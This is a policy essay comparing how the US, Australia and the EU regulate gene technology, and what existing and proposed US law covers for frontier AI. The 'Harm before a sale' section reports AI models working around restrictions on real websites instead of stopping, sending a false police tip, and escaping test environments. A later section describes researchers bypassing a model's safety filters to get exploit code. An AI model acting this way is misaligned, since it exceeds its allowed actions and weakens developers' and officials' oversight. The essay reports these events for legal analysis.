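The Australian Act took effect on June 21, 2001. It created the Gene Technology Regulator, an independent official who answers to Parliament and whose staff form the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator (OGTR). As Yusoff, in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, explains, the Act controls "dealings" with modified organisms, which include making, breeding, supplying and possessing them. A dealing is illegal unless it falls into a permitted class. Apart from special provisions for emergencies and accidental possession, the classes are:

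| Class | Typical work | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Basic molecular biology | Nobody case by case, if the work meets set conditions |
| Notifiable low risk | Research of a kind listed in the regulations, in an approved facility | The institution's own biosafety committee, which later notifies the Regulator |
| Contained licence | Riskier laboratory work, many gene therapy trials | The Regulator |
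| Release licence | Field trials, commercial crops, some live vaccines | The Regulator, after public consultation |
| GMO Register | Organisms with a safe record under an earlier licence | Nobody, once the Regulator has listed them |

Australia's Act regulates organisms according to how they were made. It defines gene technology as "any technique for the modification of genes or other genetic material", and the regulations list exceptions. Before licensing contained work or a release, the Regulator prepares a risk assessment, often 40 to 80 pages long, with advice from a scientific committee. The assessment covers only human health and the environment, so it excludes both economic benefits and lost export sales. Several state governments acted on the concern about exports themselves, banning engineered canola on marketing grounds for years after the Regulator licensed it in 2003.

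The Act added a common layer of review to Australia's existing product laws, which stayed in force. An engineered live vaccine needs both a licence from the Regulator and registration by the national medicines agency. For a crop that makes its own insecticide, the Regulator approves the planting and the pesticide agency registers the insecticide. The White House had argued in 1986 that no single statute could cover so many products. Australia's Act did not have to, because the older laws still applied.

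The drawback is that some developers need two approvals, and the agencies' definitions can diverge. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Australia’s deregulation of gene edited foods moves forward despite organic industry opposition* (2025), the food standards agency now defines genetically modified food by whether it contains "novel DNA". The Regulator still starts from the technique used to modify the organism, so the two agencies could classify the same plant differently.

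### Australia's record

OGTR's *Operations of the Gene Technology Regulator Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) states that the Regulator decided every application within the legal time limit that year and that nobody appealed. Inspectors visited 13 field trial sites, equal to 42% of those operating at the start of the year. The office found breaches of the conditions on four release licences and assessed all 98 reports of possible breaches that it received. These are the regulator's own figures, and decisions made within the time limit may still have been slow. But the figures suggest closer tracking of field trials than USDA's auditors found at APHIS in 2005.

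Research has continued on a large scale despite the duty to get permission, although nobody can count the experiments that scientists abandoned or took abroad. By June 2025 the Regulator had issued 585 licences for contained work and 188 for releases, and had refused or stopped considering only seven applications for releases. Another 3,077 low-risk projects were active. Recent licences allow the University of Melbourne to study gene drives in the malaria parasite, and two hospital-based groups to test a gene therapy for boys with a severe form of the disorder that Jesse Gelsinger had.

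The government has also loosened the rules as evidence accumulated. Since a 2011 reform, many trials of genetically modified cell therapies have needed only an institution's own review, and Yusoff cites experts who called the change "instrumental" in attracting trials to Australia. In 2024–25 the Regulator put a canola on the GMO Register, the first engineered field crop to be listed there. It had been under a commercial licence for more than twenty years.

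Changing the regulations is much easier than changing the Act. The Regulator can start a technical review at any time to keep the regulations up to date with science (OGTR 2021). A review that began in 2016 led in 2019 to an exemption for the simplest gene edits, in which a tool cuts the DNA and the cell repairs the cut without a template. The Greens party tried to get the Senate to reject the change, arguing that it would make it harder for organic farmers to guarantee food free of modified organisms, but failed.

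Governments must also review the whole scheme at least every five years. The third review began in 2017, and its main reforms include new risk tiers and a lighter permit. Officials were still finalising the new regulations in June 2026, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Proposed Amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001* (2026). Regular reviews have kept governments working on reform, but progress has still been slow.

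### How Europe authorises a crop

In 1990 the European Community adopted one directive on contained work with engineered microbes and another on the deliberate release of engineered organisms. A 2001 directive replaced the one on releases. It requires case-by-case authorisation before anyone releases or sells a genetically modified organism. It exempts some older methods, such as using radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, because breeders had relied on them for decades.

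National authorities decide on field trials in their own countries, but all the member states take part in deciding whether a crop can be sold across the Union. Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth describe the procedure in *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology*. Scientists at the European Food Safety Authority assess the crop, then representatives of the member states vote. Approval requires 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the population. If the states cannot agree, the European Commission, the Union's executive, decides. Since 2015, each country has also been able to ban an approved crop from its own fields.

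From late 1998 until 2004, the European Union approved no new engineered crops because several governments first wanted stricter rules on labelling and traceability. A World Trade Organization panel later ruled against the general halt because it caused undue delay. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe, though Lubieniechi and colleagues present the ruling as a finding that Europe had no evidence of risk.

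Approvals resumed, mainly for imports. Since 2000 the Union has approved one engineered crop for cultivation, a potato that spent 13 years under review. Its developer, BASF, withdrew it after two years of limited production. Farmers, mostly in Spain and Portugal, still grow an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. In 2019 they planted roughly 110,000 hectares of it, less than 0.1 percent of the world's 190 million hectares of engineered crops. Europe imports large amounts of engineered maize and soybeans to feed its livestock, so concern about eating these crops cannot fully explain why its farmers hardly grow them.

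Lubieniechi and colleagues, who firmly oppose process-based rules, also report that European research on engineered crops fell by 90% between 2010 and 2016, and that only five countries had open-field tests in 2017. Companies had other reasons to leave, including hostile shoppers, but a developer who expects to wait 13 years for a decision has little reason to start.

### The 2018 ruling and the law of 2026

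It was unclear whether the 2001 directive covered gene editing, because editing a plant's own genes is a form of mutagenesis, which the directive exempted. On July 25, 2018, in a case brought by a French farmers' union and its allies, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the exemption did not extend to methods that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001. A breeder could still irradiate seeds, causing thousands of unknown mutations, and sell the result without the directive's review, but needed full authorisation for a single precise edit.

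The ruling was a reasonable reading of the directive, which justified the exemption by the older methods' long safety record. The problem was that lawmakers had decided what to exempt based on the techniques they knew in 2001. The ruling was also hard to enforce. The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) acknowledges that laboratories sometimes cannot tell an edited plant from one in which the same mutation arose by chance.

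In 2021 a European Commission study concluded that the existing law was "not fit for the purpose" of regulating edited plants. The Commission proposed a replacement in July 2023, and the Union adopted it on June 17, 2026. According to the Commission, the regulation entered into force in July 2026 but will not apply until July 17, 2028, and the old rules govern edited plants until then.

The regulation creates two categories. Category 1 is for plants whose genetic changes could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding, with limits on the size and number of those changes. A public authority must verify that a plant qualifies before its developer releases it, and from then on the law treats it much like any other plant. APHIS's 2020 rule, by contrast, let developers decide that a plant was exempt. Edited plants that don't qualify for category 1 go into category 2 and stay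 under the existing law, with some adjustments.

Plants designed to tolerate herbicides cannot enter category 1, however simple the edit. The regulation's stated reason is that growing them badly can produce resistant weeds or increase herbicide use, harms that the Ninth Circuit held were outside APHIS's plant pest authority. Plants edited to make a known insecticide are also excluded.

The reform covers only plants, so the mushroom that APHIS declined to regulate in 2016 would still need full authorisation in Europe after 2028. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that 30 farming and food organisations supported the law after more than eight years of negotiation. Critics in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) called the law a failure to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

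### Comparison on the five tests

| Test | United States | Australia | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Varies by product; most private laboratory work falls outside | Research, release and sale; simplest edits exempt since 2019 | Laboratory work with microbes, and all releases and sales |
| Powers | From premarket approval of drugs to voluntary consultation on food | Licence required before riskier work begins | Authorisation required before release or sale |
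| Courts | APHIS lost its 2020 crop rule in 2024 | No appeals in 2024–25 | The 2018 ruling confirmed that the law covers gene editing |
| Adaptation | APHIS began reform in 2004 and is back under its 1987 rules | Three years to exempt simple edits; wider reform unfinished after nine | Ten years from the 2018 ruling until new rules apply |
| Cost | About three years for an average crop petition in 2011 | Taxpayers have funded the regulator; partial fees are coming | 13 years for one potato |

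The greatest strength of dedicated laws is how much they cover. Scotts's bluegrass fell outside APHIS's rules, but the company would have needed a licence for it in Australia and authorisation in Europe. The European court case was also about how far an exemption extended, not whether any agency had power over engineered plants.

The cost figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the three systems. Lubieniechi and colleagues blame process-based rules for approval costs so high that small companies and public breeders dropped out. But they also report that multinationals developed 89% of the 147 plants approved in Canada, and public breeders developed one. Canada regulates crops under its existing seed law and looks at new traits, whatever method produced them. Expensive safety testing can therefore exclude small developers even where there is no dedicated statute or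 process-based trigger.

### The statute, its content and public opinion

Australia's experience makes it hard to blame Europe's results on having a dedicated law. Both laws are cautious, and both apply based on the technique used to modify an organism. A more important difference is that in Australia one official decides each licence application, while ministers set only general policy. In Europe, national governments vote on each crop, so politicians can delay one that the scientific assessors have cleared.

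That gave public opinion much more influence over European approvals. Lubieniechi and colleagues trace European hostility to a series of food safety failures in the late 1990s and to campaigns by environmental groups. Australians are not very enthusiastic either, with 53% supporting the use of gene technology in food in a survey published in 2024. But when Australian states acted on market worries about canola, they used their own laws, and the Regulator's safety decision stood.

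In 1996, New Zealand passed a law covering new organisms. Farmers Weekly reports that an international tracker classed the country as "highly regulated" and Australia as "lightly regulated". One New Zealand company tests its engineered clover and ryegrass in the Australian state of Victoria, and its chief executive described the process there as smooth. New Zealand's government based large parts of a 2024 bill on the Australian legislation.

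Lubieniechi and colleagues note that the European Union approved drugs made in the milk or eggs of engineered goats, rabbits and chickens before the United States did. Drug regulators made those decisions, and the public objected much less to medicines than to food. Europe's problem was therefore specific to crops and how it approved them.

Europe's experience shows one danger of a dedicated law, which is that it can lock in early judgements. The 2001 directive wrote an early judgement about which techniques were risky into legislation, and changing it required the agreement of the European Parliament and most national governments. Existing law can also lock in early judgements, since APHIS is again using a test from 1987. Australia reduced the danger by putting many technical exceptions in regulations, which officials could change without amending the Act.

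### Lessons that Australian writers draw for AI

In *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years* (October 2024), Powles and Yusoff proposed the gene technology scheme as a model for AI. They credited its success to a regulator whose only mission is safety, expert committees shielded from lobbying, and public consultation on risk. The mandatory rules that Australia's government was then proposing for high-risk AI would have let developers judge whether their own systems were high-risk. In *From Biotech to AI* (2023), Pucci asked what biotechnology could teach AI regulators, though she expected Australia to look to Europe's AI Act.

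In a later article on AI in health care, Yusoff develops the case by arguing that an AI system's risks change as developers train it and as people find new uses for it, so a regulator should be involved from the research stage and stay involved after release. Yusoff also wants safety bodies inside hospitals and companies, modelled on the biosafety committees and answerable to a public regulator.

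The article concedes that this approach would "likely curb innovation and uptake", but accepts this because safety should come first in health care. Powles and Yusoff had gone further in 2024, writing that such regulation saves innovation. The Australian record supports a weaker claim, that research can continue under a licensing law.

Scale is a harder problem. Yusoff counts 944 licence applications in the scheme's history and 231 active biosafety committees, compared with about 650 AI companies based in Australia and many foreign ones that serve Australians. The proposed solution is to work sector by sector and delegate routine reviews. Australia's experience with gene technology supports delegation. OGTR's totals to June 2025 show about 15,000 notifications of low-risk work and fewer than 1,000 applications for the two main licences, so institutions' own committees handled roughly 94%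 of these cases.

But those committees work from a published list of low-risk experiments, which officials based on long experience with similar work. Nobody has an equally well-tested list for the most capable AI models. The Australian scheme also stayed manageable because the regulator closely examined only a small share of the technology's uses.

The government did not take up the proposal. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 left out the mandatory rules it had been considering and relied mainly on existing laws.

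## What existing United States law reaches in frontier AI

Many Americans support Australia's decision to rely mainly on existing laws for AI, and their argument resembles the White House's 1986 argument for regulating genetic engineering under existing law. They are right that much American law applies to AI, but most of it regulates what companies sell or what people do to each other. A frontier model can cause harm earlier, while its developer is still testing it.

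### The case that current law is enough

Most laws apply whatever tool someone uses. Someone who clones a voice with AI to steal from a pensioner commits fraud, just as they would if they imitated the voice themselves. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks civil rights law even if software did the sorting. A company needs the FDA's permission to sell software that diagnoses cancer, and people can sue the maker of a defective product that injures them. The officials and judges who apply these laws also know their fields, while a new AI agency would have to learn medicine, banking and employment from scratch.

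In April 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department's civil rights division jointly declared that their powers covered automated systems. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". In January 2025, after the change of administration, the employment commission took down its guidance on AI. In April President Trump told agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, in which a neutral-looking rule harms one group more than others. Algorithms are especially likely to discriminate in this way. Congress had not changed the statutes, but officials had largely stopped using them for this purpose.

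People favor relying on existing law for different reasons. Klarman and Conner's *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law* (2024) treats "vigorously enforcing the laws on the books" as a first step for agencies. Free-market groups more often treat existing law as a reason to hold back from new regulation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Free to Prosper* (2025) advises Congress to act only where "existing laws are demonstrated to come up short", and adds that "many fraudulent practices are already covered by existing law". The Cato Institute (June 2026) listed "considering existing regulations that might already cover concerns" first among its principles for AI policy.

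These groups also trust courts to adapt old rules. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) argues, in the context of copyright, that judges "have repeatedly shown an ability to apply general principles" to new technology. For example, Congress banned "unfair or deceptive" business practices decades before companies kept customer records online, and the FTC later used that ban to demand reasonable data security. Most of the companies the FTC accused settled, so courts seldom had to decide whether the ban covered data security.

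The last part of the argument is that a new law may lock in early mistakes. Juan Londono, a policy analyst at Cato, warns against "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology" before people understand its benefits. Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, told a House committee in 2025 that European rules treat entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent". Europe's long struggle to update its law on engineered crops gives some support to the worry about locking in mistakes.

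The argument is strongest on uses of AI, which supply nearly all its examples. It is weaker on dangers in the models themselves, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute called "highly speculative" in January 2025. Later events have undercut that judgement. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that the lawyer Charlie Bullock credits with "unprecedented cyber capabilities" in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). By that summer, members of Congress from both parties were citing models that had escaped from their developers' tests.

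### Six kinds of law

In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (July 2024), the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, examined whether the government could use eleven sets of existing powers to track and license AI chips, the training of frontier models and the release of those models. LawAI concluded that a robust system "would almost certainly require new legislation", although several existing statutes could authorize parts of it. Congress has changed those statutes little since then, but two presidents have used them very differently.

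Four of the six laws below were not written with national security in mind, and the other two were not written with AI in mind:

| Law | What triggers it | When it acts | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection (FTC Act) | An unfair or deceptive business practice | Usually after harm, though likely harm is enough | Changes in practice, outside audits, deletion of a model |
| Medical device law | A product intended to diagnose or treat disease | Before sale, for all but low-risk devices | Evidence of safety and effectiveness |
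| Product liability | An injury from a defective product | After harm | Payment to the injured person |
| Computer crime (Computer Fraud and Abuse Act) | A person's intentional access to a computer without permission | After the intrusion | Fines, prison, damages |
| Defense Production Act | A presidential decision that national defence requires it | Before harm | Information, priority for government orders |
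| Export controls | Transfer of controlled technology abroad or to a foreign national | Before the transfer | A licence |

**Consumer protection** law covers the widest range of conduct. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC could argue that selling a carelessly tested model meets this test. It could also pursue a developer whose product gives criminals the means to deceive people. But the agency would have to bring one case at a time, and LawAI found little sign that it wanted to police AI safety. FTC staff deal with scams and privacy, and have little experience of weapons or cyberattacks. The FTC can also order companies to hand over information for an industry study without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, so the government could at least learn what developers are doing.

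Medical device law is the only one of the six that routinely makes a developer prove something before sale. FDA has authorized more than a thousand devices that use AI. Whether a product counts as a device depends on what its maker intends it to do, which FDA judges largely from how the company describes and markets it. A program sold to read mammograms is a device, while a general chatbot that gives a user the same advice usually isn't. Developers can design products to fall outside the law, as Scotts did with its bluegrass.

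Product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed for years about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim go ahead against Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot app, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. The company settled in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question. The threat of such suits may make a developer more careful, as Bayer's rice settlement presumably did for seed companies. But people can sue only after someone is hurt, and tort law usually doesn't compensate third parties for purely financial losses. A developer also cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

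The computer crime statute dates from 1986, the same year as the Coordinated Framework. Congress aimed it at people who break into computers, and prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind. If someone tells a model to break into a hospital's network, that person has clearly committed an offence. If a model breaks into the network by itself during a test, and nobody at the company intended or expected it, prosecutors may have nobody to charge.

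LawAI considered the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, the most promising of the powers it examined. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies. President Biden used it in his AI order to make developers report on training runs, security, and safety tests, and the Commerce Department said in January 2024 that it had begun requiring reports. Critics objected that the Act was about producing things, not restricting them. LawAI found that argument legally dubious, but noted that officials had mainly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, while Biden's order created a standing duty to report. No court settled the point, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

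Most of the Act's powers, including section 705, also expire unless Congress keeps renewing them. They lapsed on September 30, 2025, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* reports. Congress revived them and then extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would add five years but set new conditions on the power to direct private production. EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reports that the president invoked the Act on October 22, so he still treated at least part of it as available that autumn. One permanent section gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they cooperate under an agreement the president has approved, which could help developers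 who want to agree on safety standards or slow down together.

Export controls work fastest. The Commerce Department keeps a list of technology that companies may not send to certain countries without a licence. It can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect and no public comment, as it did to the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the most powerful unpublished models to the list, but the Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls against two of Anthropic's commercial models.

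### One model from training to publication

These legal provisions look quite different when applied over the life of a single model. For example, a developer with no government contracts might be building a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

The developer first trains the model, which takes months and a great many chips. No federal statute requires it to ask permission or tell anyone. The president could try to demand a report under section 705, if that section is in force, but no such demand is now in effect. Copyright law can matter a good deal at this stage, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. But copyright law protects authors' income, and a model trained entirely on licensed text could be just as dangerous. The government has no list of who is training which models. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*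 (Hadfield 2026) proposes that governments register frontier models, much as Fredrickson's committee wanted in 1977 to register recombinant DNA projects.

Next, the developer uses the model internally to write code and run experiments. The developer has sold nothing, so consumer protection and device law have little to apply to. If the model damages an outsider's computers, their owner might sue for negligence. Export controls can apply even inside an American office, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee counts as an export. But this rule applies only if the Commerce Department has already placed the model under export controls, and it depends on the employee's nationality, which has nothing to do with whether the model is safe.

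Much more law applies once the developer offers the model online. The FTC can act on false claims about it, injured users can sue, and banks and hospitals that use it must follow their own sectors' rules. But no statute requires the developer to show that the model is safe before launch, unless the developer markets it for something like diagnosis. In practice, export controls are the main exception, since an online service normally has foreign customers.

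Finally, the developer might publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which anyone with enough computing power can use to run a copy. Export rules generally do not cover software "published" without restrictions. A company may therefore need a licence to sell a controlled model to one foreign customer, but not to publish it for everyone. If the Commerce Department tried to narrow that exemption, it would face a First Amendment challenge, because courts in the 1990s struck down export rules against publishing encryption software. LawAI thinks the government would have a better case with weights, because they instruct a computer and communicate nothing to a reader. A law against knowingly helping someone make biological weapons might also apply to some models, though proving knowledge would be hard and nobody has used the law that way.

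Publishing is also the only step that a developer cannot reverse. Spraying bacteria on a field is similarly irreversible, and EPA required a permit for it.

### Harm before a sale

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by federal agencies. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The same month, Fortune's "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip" described a July case in which a model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

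That model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had been on sale for months, so the public already knew about it when the incident happened. But no customer was involved, nobody was deceived in a purchase, and as far as is known nobody at Anthropic meant to mislead the police. The incident therefore did not meet most of the legal triggers in the table, and no general federal law required Anthropic to report it.

The one spam message did trivial harm and would not justify a licensing system on its own. Other incidents were more serious. When sponsors introduced a House bill in July, Representative Erin Houchin said in a release from the Office of Rep. Trahan that one of the country's most advanced systems had just escaped its developer's test environment and reached systems "it was never supposed to touch". In September, a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders in a letter published by ARI (2026)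 that developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

Product law applies too late to frontier AI, as it does to genetic engineering research. AI developers also have a strong reason to use a model before selling it, because the model can help build its successor.

### What the states require

Three states have passed laws aimed at this stage. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, which no federal law requires. New York's RAISE Act is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes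 Federal* finds that a federal draft of June 2026 closely followed the three states' approach.

These statutes were written for frontier AI, so the United States no longer relies only on existing law to regulate it. They mainly require transparency. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, an analysis by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the central gap is that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be good enough. A company writes its own framework and can later weaken it, and ARI contends that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. ARI is campaigning for stricter federal law, but its description of the statutes is accurate. The reporting duties are also narrow. California counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury,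 so the false police tip would not qualify.

The European Union has gone further by passing a dedicated law, the AI Act of 2024, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. But according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems seems not to cover a cyber incident at Hugging Face because it caused no physical damage, a problem the European Commission has tried to fix through guidelines.

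### The White House's voluntary arrangements

At the start of June 2026, the White House issued an executive order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal law the next day, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). The order provides for government testing of frontier models before release, but developers' participation is voluntary. Like the Coordinated Framework, the order cannot create a legal duty that no statute supports.

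President Trump and leading companies went further on September 29, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Reuters reported on December 3, in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

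Audits could cover training and internal use, where federal statutes are weakest, and the White House arranged them within months, while Congress was still debating. But a company could withdraw from the accord without breaking the law. It would have reasons to stay, as crop developers had reasons to complete FDA's voluntary food consultations, since customers and officials would notice if it left. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes an administration that regularly holds back new models "based on unspecified criteria". A developer that needs officials' goodwill to release its next model may not feel free to withdraw, and the public has no written standard for judging the company or the officials.

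### The bills in Congress

Congress has been trying to write that standard. In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Democrat Lori Trahan among its supporters. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows how it would have filled most of the empty stages in the example. Duties would grow with a developer's size:

| Developer | Main duties in the July bill |
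|---|---|
| Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and undergo a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Also give a licensed outside verifier continuous access to records |

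The bill would also have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, roughly one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would have lasted 45 days and a final order 90, and renewal would have required a new finding. The developer could have had a quick hearing, where the government would have had to justify the order, and could then have gone to court. Disobeying an order would have carried a penalty of up to $10 million a day. No federal official could have restricted a model on those grounds in any other way, including through export controls.

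The July version of the FRONTIER Act had two weaknesses. It barred new state requirements on the same subjects, although its own safety duties left developers much discretion. It also relied heavily on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that the bill created this position in a single line of its definitions. The FDA's experience with drugs suggests that expert staff and money matter as much as legal powers.

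Trahan released a revised version of the bill in November. It no longer overrides stronger state laws, but still sets no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, which is a loss because Republicans control the House until January and because disagreement about state law also helped kill the recombinant DNA bills of 1977. A Senate draft would have overridden state laws as well, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Bipartisan Senate talks had stalled by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

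The SAFE AI Act is stricter. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on November 19 and a draft on December 2. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors call it a "floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Under the draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, which would address the problem of intent in computer crime law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could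 also limit how quickly a company's models gain new capabilities.

Supporters of existing law would see this as the kind of rigid early rule they fear, and a power to set the pace of research would be remarkable under any statute. The Cato Institute's response to Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft was more qualified. The institute preferred narrow rules for specific applications, but agreed that any national framework should come from Congress, and that neither a patchwork of state laws nor a series of temporary executive orders was the right approach.

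The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, has suggested avoiding some of the rigidity by regulating the few large companies that build frontier models, as the government does with banks and insurers, instead of trying to define dangerous models or uses in a statute. That would suit a technology whose details change every few months. FRONTIER already partly follows this approach by tying its heavier duties to revenue and spending, though it still uses a computing threshold to decide who is covered.

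None of these bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft that its sponsors have not introduced. A third proposal, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, appeared in the same week as that draft and would require government approval before any advanced model's release. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Bills still pending in January will lapse, including those on DNA screening. If the SAFE AI Act passed, the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

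## The June 2026 export control order on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, a few weeks before Representative Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department used export control law to bar foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's commercial models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a government licence. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, and the department withdrew the controls eighteen days later. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of such controls on a particular frontier model. No court has ruled on whether the order was legal.

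### Three days from release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, which the company considered better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

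Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to the White House.

The two sides disagree about what happened next and how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor, that the government already knew about them, and that other public models could find them too.

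Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Its restrictions covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for all customers but kept its older models available.

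### How access came back

On June 26 Lutnick wrote again to say that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the exemption covered a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not cover Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded model, which therefore stayed unavailable for longer. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

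By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The new filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic reported that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Anthropic also repeated Amazon's experiment on other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If these results are right, shutting down Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but Lutnick's letter contained no analysis to compare it with.

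The company made four commitments when the models returned:

- to give government evaluators early access to new models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- to tell officials quickly about serious ways around those safeguards;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary common standard.

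These commitments could make future models safer, and the early testing goes further than any federal statute requires. But Anthropic made them while trying to get its products back on sale, and they do not bind its competitors.

### What the law treats as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export in two main ways.

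Under US export control law, an export can be sending an item out of the United States, physically or electronically. It can also be releasing technology or source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to a foreign person inside the country. This is called a deemed export, and the law treats it as an export to the country where the person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign.

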